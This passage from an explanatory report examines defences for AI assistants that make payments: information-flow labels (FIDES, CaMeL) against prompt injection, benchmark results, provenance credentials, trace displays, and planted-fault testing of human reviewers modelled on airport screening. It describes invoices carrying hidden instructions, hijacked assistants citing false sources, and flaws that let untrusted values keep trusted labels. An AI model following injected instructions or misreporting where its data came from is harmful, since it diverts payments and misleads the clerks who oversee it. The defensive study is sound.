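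The eight lost recruits can't explain the result by themselves. Even if all of them had used their own accounts and refused to log in without the image, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have entered their passwords. The pressure to finish the task is a more serious objection. Lee and Bauer reduced that pressure in a later study, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, by moving the experiment out of the classroom. They had 482 people use an invented bank's website from their own computers, most of them for at least five days. When the image disappeared at the last login, 73% entered their passwords. Higher pay, more practice with the image and extra reminders about security made no measurable difference.

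Lee and Bauer also describe a study in which about 60% of users detected a fake login page. Those users were taking computer science courses, knew that attacks were coming and earned marks for spotting them. The researchers excluded some students who made no effort to look.

These results suggest only that most people carry on when a familiar sign of safety disappears, at least if a plausible notice explains why. The results don't show that people ignore every display, and an easily added sign that stops 8% of thefts may still be worth having.

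If the screen showed a green tick beside registered account numbers and nothing beside the others, the clerk checking the €4,800 printing invoice would have to notice a missing tick. It would be better to display "This account number came from an email and is not in the supplier register". The message should also be rare, because people can stop noticing a mark that appears every time, as may have happened with HAT-Lab's persistent reminder.

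### Labels that the model can't write

An assistant can cite its own sources, for example by writing "Account number taken from the supplier register" in its summary. But a hijacked assistant can write the same sentence about a thief's account number, and an honest one can cite the wrong record by mistake. The citation only shows where to look, so it is useful only if a clerk or a program opens the register and finds the number there.

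Alternatively, software outside the model can label each piece of data when it arrives and keep the label attached as the data moves. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Microsoft called FIDES. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from several pieces of data is trusted only if all of them are. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

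Language models complicate this, because the software can't tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes has to count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. With the printing invoice, it could work like this:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from Northern Print. The software labels the request as trusted.
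2. The email tool fetches the invoice. It came from an unknown sender, so the software labels its text as untrusted.
3. The software stores the text under a name such as "email_1" and gives the planning model only that name. Any instructions hidden in the invoice never reach the planning model.
4. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the invoice and extracts the account number. The number inherits the untrusted label.
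5. The planning model asks the payment tool to pay that account.
6. Before the tool runs, the software applies the company's rule that account numbers must be trusted. This one isn't, so the software stops the payment or asks the clerk.

If the assistant takes the account number from the supplier register instead, the payment goes ahead. The company can set a different rule for each field, so it might accept an invoice date from an email but never an account number.

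The invoice can still mislead the second model into extracting the wrong number, but the label prevents the payment tool from acting on that number. The label also has to stay with the data when it is saved to the assistant's memory. Otherwise the software may later treat a false note about the firm's bank as trusted.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses similar tracking. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that one model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program and records which values came from which others. In his example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in an email and send Bob a reminder. Because the address came from the email, the system asks before sending the message unless the user already trusts that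 address.

### Fewer attacks, but less finished work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no rules, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks. With the rules switched on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any, so the rules alone were enough to stop these attacks. FIDES got more work done under the rules, as the table of completed tasks shows.

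| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking, FIDES completed only about half as many tasks as the agent without rules. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, and the rules are designed to block that. Other tasks failed because the model confused the names of the stored texts. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

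Later tests of CaMeL show a similar tradeoff between security and completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of them with its rules off and 37.5% with them on. With the rules on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may account for some of the difference.

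No successes in 629 attempts is normally consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.5%, and real attackers adapt to the defence. The better reason for confidence is that these rules don't depend on recognising an attack. Unlike a filter, which has to classify an email as suspicious, a rule about account numbers works the same way however convincing the email is.

That confidence depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's labels are wrong. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL labeled the result as trusted. Labels can also be wrong when a program skips a step. Suppose a program marks an account as approved, then reads an email and withdraws the approval if the email says the account is closed. If the email says the account is open, the program skips the withdrawal and the approval keeps its trusted label, even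 though the outcome depended on the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that its system inherits this problem. Wrongly labeling a value as trusted could do more harm than leaving it unlabeled, because both the software and the clerk would rely on the label.

Hiding data is also harder when an agent works through a computer's screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that FIDES left the planning model unable to see anything on the screen. The researchers let the model learn the answers to yes-or-no questions, but enough answers would reveal everything, so they also limited the number of steps.

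Even perfect labels can't reveal every attack. Garby and colleagues built an agent with mathematical proofs that its labels follow the data correctly. The agent can also mark an untrusted file as acceptable when the user's request depends on it. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. When the agent couldn't accept untrusted files, it resisted this attack but also couldn't do the task with the genuine file. The label correctly shows that the instructions came from a file, but the user had asked the agent to follow that file, so someone still has to know what the bill should say.

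### Content Credentials and what their absence means

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a camera or program attaches Content Credentials to a photo, video or other media file as a signed record of where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the specification. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and Adobe has built it into its editing software.

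A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the signed statements. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal edits that no program recorded, or prove that the scene in a photo was real. If someone photographed a forged invoice with a signing camera, the credential would accurately describe how the photo was made but wouldn't show that the invoice was forged.

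*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) identifies further gaps in the C2PA specification. The specification guarantees only that software can detect changes to certain parts of a file, and two approved programs may disagree on whether a credential is valid. The paper also criticises some of C2PA's supporters for overstating what the technology can prove.

A missing credential usually means very little. Credentials are optional, and taking a screenshot, converting a file or uploading it to most websites removes them. Suppose a company receives photos of damaged goods with refund claims, and 20% of the photos are fake. If 10% of genuine photos arrive with a credential and no fakes do, the chance that a photo without one is fake is

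0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.22, or 22%.

The missing credential has barely changed the estimate. If 99% of genuine photos arrived with one, the chance would be

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.96, or 96%.

A missing credential is therefore strong evidence only where genuine files almost always have one. A company could ensure this for its own records by having its scanners sign every page and its archive preserve the signatures. Software should then flag an unsigned page, because the bank experiments suggest that people would overlook a missing symbol.

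Some files also contain a watermark, a hidden signal in the image itself that can survive when the credential is lost. If the watermark conflicts with the credential's signed history, the reviewer has a specific reason to investigate.

A camera with well-protected keys deserves more trust than an app that anyone could tamper with, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) found no guidance yet on how a display should show the public this difference. It warns that people could trust the results too much.

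### Displays that trace an agent's actions

An action trace lists what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. Traces can run to hundreds of lines, so researchers have designed displays that make them easier to follow.

*AgentGUI* (2026) tested one such display with eight people, who answered questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. They answered 93% correctly with the new display and 80% with an existing dashboard. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual trace called VibeTrace with the ordinary text output of a coding agent. Participants answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten recorded sessions, such as where an error was or what had caused it. The results favoured the visual trace.

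Both studies show that a clearer trace helps people who know what they are looking for. But asking people where an error is tells them there is one. A clerk who receives a normal-looking payment gets no such hint, so these results provide little evidence about how often people notice silent corruption. A clearer display can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found.

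*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews several studies of how people read traces. Seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and quick judgements rather than full reviews. Four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on. A comparison of oversight methods for computer-operating agents found that the method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than their ability to correct them. That is a reason to stop bad actions before they reach a reviewer, rather than rely on a better display afterwards.

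Software outside the agent should record each tool call in the trace, because the agent's own commentary has the same weakness as its summary.

### When to ask and when to block

Labels can reduce the number of approvals people have to give. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how many approvals agents would need to complete AgentDojo's tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48. An agent that asked only when an action broke a label rule needed about 32, and FIDES needed about 19.

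Asking reviewers fewer questions also means that a larger share of the questions matter. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and all 10 are among the 500 that use an account number from an email. A clerk who has to approve every payment sees one fraud in 1,000, while a clerk who sees only the payments labelled as using an emailed account number sees one in 50.

But Kolluri and colleagues ran their test without people, assuming that a person would approve the right actions and stop the attacks. They left the design of the approval screen, including how to show the labels, to future work. In Anthropic's test, people approved 86% of dangerous commands. If the clerk did equally badly, eight or nine of the 10 fraudulent payments would go through even though the labels flagged all of them.

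For payments, the label should therefore trigger a block by itself, and clicking "Approve" should not be enough to lift the block. The clerk could release the payment by calling the supplier on a known number. If these calls reveal 90% of frauds, the company stops nine of the 10. After a successful call, an authorised employee can add the new account to the supplier register so that the next genuine invoice is not blocked. Automatic blocks also suit other actions where the company can state the rule in advance and the harm is hard to reverse, such as giving the assistant new permissions or sending customer records to an unknown address.

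A display is more useful when the decision depends on something only the person knows. If a manager asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a file, software can't determine whether the file contains the instructions the manager had in mind. The screen should show the file's name, who last changed it and exactly what the assistant is about to do.

Kolluri and colleagues also let a person accept a whole document instead of approving each action that depends on it. An email listing ten jobs then needs one approval instead of ten. This suits a list of meetings to schedule, where mistakes are easy to correct, but with a list of payments, one careless approval would release all ten.

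Blocking untrusted text would prevent the assistant from doing work such as writing a market report, where almost all the material comes from outside the company. The software can instead attach the source to each figure as it enters the report and check that the figure appears in that source. The reader still has to decide whether the source is right, but can start with the figures that would change a decision.

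## Testing reviewers with planted faults: airport screening

A source label shows a reader where to look for an error, but the reader still has to notice it. Airports face the same problem with screeners, who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Screeners see real bombs and guns so rarely that their ordinary work gives almost no evidence of how many they would catch. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. TIP is a planted test, meaning a known fault put before a reviewer to measure or sustain their attention.

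Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how TIP worked at a European airport:

1. Software chose about 3% of bags at random and added a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other forbidden item.
2. A screener who suspected a forbidden item pressed a button.
3. The system immediately told the screener whether the item was a planted picture. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it. If not, staff searched the bag.
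4. The system recorded whether the screener had caught or missed the planted picture.

The weapon exists only on the screen, so missing it endangers nobody. Screeners know that TIP monitors them. The European Union requires extra training for those who score below a set threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

### People miss more when targets are rare

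TIP is also meant to make weapons seem less rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial luggage images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later experiments that also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

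How rarely each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, which could explain some of the gap.

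One explanation for these misses is that people who seldom find anything get used to answering "nothing there" quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that such misses are easy to reduce if people can correct their answers. But Chen and Howe note that being able to correct answers does not remove the effect in harder searches. An "undo" button might therefore help a clerk who clicked "Approve" too fast, but not one who never noticed the wrong account number.

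### Ability and readiness

A reviewer can miss more bad items because they have become worse at telling good items from bad ones, or because they now need stronger evidence before calling an item bad. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions, separates these two causes. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell good items from bad ones, and the *criterion* is the amount of evidence a person requires before calling an item bad.

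Suppose we can express a clerk's suspicion of each payment as a number. For good payments, these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bad payments, they follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the clerk's sensitivity, written *d*′. The clerk stops every payment whose number exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

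A clerk with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a criterion of 1.28, because 10% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. For 80% of bad payments to lie above it too, their average must be 0.84 higher, so

*d*′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12.

If the clerk becomes more reluctant and stops only 1% of good payments, the criterion rises to 2.33, which is 0.21 above the average bad payment. Only about 42% of bad payments lie above that point, so the catch rate falls from 80% to about 42%, even though the clerk is just as good at telling good payments from bad.

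Reluctance isn't always a mistake. The table shows what each criterion would mean for 100,000 payments, of which 100 are bad.

| | Criterion of 1.28 | Criterion of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments stopped | 80 | 42 |
| Good payments stopped | 9,990 | 999 |

The lower criterion catches 38 more bad payments but raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 237 for each extra catch. If each false alarm costs €10 in staff time, each extra catch costs roughly €2,370. That would be worth paying to stop a fraud of €4,800, but not one of €1,000.

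*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets become rare. The criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity changed by only 0.13, which could be chance. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift is probably too large, because small studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with usable data. Still, the direction was consistent enough that the researchers expect future studies to find it too.

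The catch rate can also rise simply because screeners flag bags on weaker evidence, so a rise shows greater ability only if the false alarm rate has not risen too.

### Whether planted targets help

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect in 2007, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was interrupting a long series of images with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right.

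Chen and Howe report that targets appeared in 2% of 1,000 ordinary images, among which the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, with targets in half the images in each burst. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had changed their criterion. Two later studies, one with specialists who screen for cervical cancer and one with airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

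Chen and Howe tried a steadier approach for breast screening. In Australia, two radiologists read each scan. Chen and Howe gave each image to one reader instead and used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, catches and false alarms both rose, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Only 13 people read the images with planted targets, and they were not radiologists, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

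Newer experiments are more encouraging, but the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target planted most often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. In one experiment with 81 students, the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary screens. Four in five of the planted targets were the same letter. Students' catch rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, one of the letters never appeared as a planted target, and its catch rate did not improve.

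Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the planted screens, which may explain the result. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students were not simply saying "target" more often, but there were too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity properly.

Wolfe and colleagues found a similar limit in 2007. People were better at finding a rare tool when another tool appeared often, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of planted weapons would make people better at finding weapons in general.

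Feedback can help or harm performance. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, so every message reminded people that targets exist. Students who received this feedback did better overall, but planted targets helped even without it. A company that plants faults should therefore tell the clerk about each one, but not display "Correct" after every good payment.

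These laboratory results may not carry over to TIP, because the experiments planted far more targets. When Becker and colleagues added planted screens, 40% of all screens contained a target, whereas TIP adds a weapon to only a few bags per hundred. They cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with TIP than at those without it. But airports that adopt TIP may differ in staff or training, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

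### What a TIP score measures

Buser and colleagues tested whether TIP scores predict the detection of real weapons by comparing them with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry forbidden objects through security. They had about 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners over four years, and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of the real objects. The odds of a catch rose by a little under 50% for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score, which would raise a 79% chance of catching an object to about 85%.

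TIP is therefore useful for comparing screeners, but its scores can be higher than the catch rate for real objects. The average TIP score at this airport rose over the four years and passed 90%, well above the 79% in covert tests. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the covert tests had their own mix of objects and difficulty levels. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert tests in one dataset and none in another.

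Screeners may have improved with practice, or they may have come to recognize the pictures. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each and replaced at least 10% of them a year. Each library showed every item from four angles, so it contained only about 250 different items. A screener with an average workload saw 345 planted pictures in six months, or 2,760 over the whole period, and almost certainly saw some more than once.

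Some pictures also look artificial. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 TIP images, each with and without the planted item. Items at an odd angle, which appeared in about one image in six, were easier to catch. But the researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Artificial-looking pictures therefore explain little of the difference between a TIP score above 90% and a catch rate of 79%.

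Testing programmes can also break down without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had switched TIP off on some new machines for an extended period because of software problems. It had no process for checking that every airport had sent in its results. In 2015, the TSA also found that one of its covert-testing programmes had produced unreliable results, and that the pass rates probably overstated screeners' true performance.

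An outside test that year went much worse. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that the TSA failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a Department of Homeland Security test. GAO explains that the test also challenged the machines and procedures, so 95% isn't the miss rate for people who read X-ray images. GAO's public report leaves out the TIP scores, so readers can't use it to compare them with that result.

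### Simulated phishing

Many companies already test their employees with fake phishing emails, which imitate a criminal's attempt to steal a password. Anyone who clicks sees a short lesson.

The share of people who click depends partly on how convincing the message is, so a company could make its staff look better or worse by choosing a different message. A lower click rate in the next test is evidence of improvement only if the two messages were equally convincing.

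A company can survive a low catch rate for phishing if the same message goes to many people, because one report can protect everyone. If 100 people receive the same message and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994, or 99.4%.

A fraudulent payment that only one clerk sees has no such protection.

### Planting faults in AI review

A company could test the clerk who approves the AI assistant's payments in much the same way that airports test screeners:

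1. An employee copies an old payment and changes one detail, such as the account number. The assistant has no access to the list of tests.
2. The test payment joins the clerk's queue at a random time and appears on the approval device like any other.
3. The clerk approves or rejects it.
4. The bank recognises the test and refuses to pay, whatever the clerk decided.
5. The device tells the clerk that it was a test and, if the clerk missed the fault, points it out.

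This test checks the person, whereas a known-answer record checks the assistant's processing. It measures the clerk's catch rate. If the clerk catches 40 of 50 faults, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 250 tests. If a clerk handles 300 payments a week and 2% of them are tests, the clerk would see six tests a week, so 50 tests would take about eight weeks and 250 would take most of a year.

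A manager should be careful about ranking clerks by score. Two clerks with the same true catch rate of 80% will differ by at least ten percentage points about a quarter of the time after 50 tests each. Buser and colleagues found that separating good screeners from weak ones took about 100 tests per screener for a rough indication, and an average of 214 to meet the usual minimum standard for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Ten clerks together would complete 250 tests in about four weeks, which is enough to judge the approval process but not each clerk.

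The company should also record how many good payments each clerk stops. Otherwise a clerk can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Ordinary TIP has this weakness because it records only catches and misses. Buser and colleagues point out that a version that shows complete stored images of bags can also measure false alarms, because it can include harmless bags.

With tests added, the clerk would also see bad payments more often. If 1 real payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, adding tests equal to 2% of payments raises the share of bad payments to about 21 in 1,000. That is still far below the shares in the experiments where planted targets helped, so the company shouldn't count on a large improvement. Anthropic's test with a swapped command doesn't settle the question, because each person saw only one planted command.

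The greatest practical danger is that a test fault takes effect. If the clerk approves a test payment and the bank doesn't recognise it as a test, the money will go out. The changed account should therefore belong to the company, so that no money is lost. In software, the tool that releases new code should refuse any version that contains a planted bug, because a person could forget to remove it.

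A test payment that the bank receives and then refuses keeps the approval screen accurate. Changing only what the screen displays, as TIP does, would require software that can falsify it, and an attacker who took over that software could use it to hide a real fraud.

Clerks will learn to recognise tests that repeat the same suppliers or the same kind of error. They may also stop looking for anything else. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that if every test has a wrong account number, clerks will get better at checking account numbers but no better at noticing a duplicate invoice or a missing contract condition. The company should vary the faults, base some of them on real incidents and retire those that nearly everyone catches. It should also hire outsiders to try a realistic fraud occasionally, as airports do with covert tests, and check that the planned tests are still reaching the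 queue.

Even a varied set of tests can give a badly inflated score if its faults are easier to see than real ones. Suppose clerks catch 80% of test payments, all of which contain a visible mismatch. If 90% of real bad payments come with nothing on the screen to distinguish them from good ones, and the false alarm rate is 2%, the true catch rate is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 2% = 9.8%.

The company can find this out by including test payments in which the assistant's summary and the approval screen show the same account number, which belongs to a thief. A clerk who sees only the summary and the screen will approve nearly all of these payments, but one who also has the supplier register can catch them.
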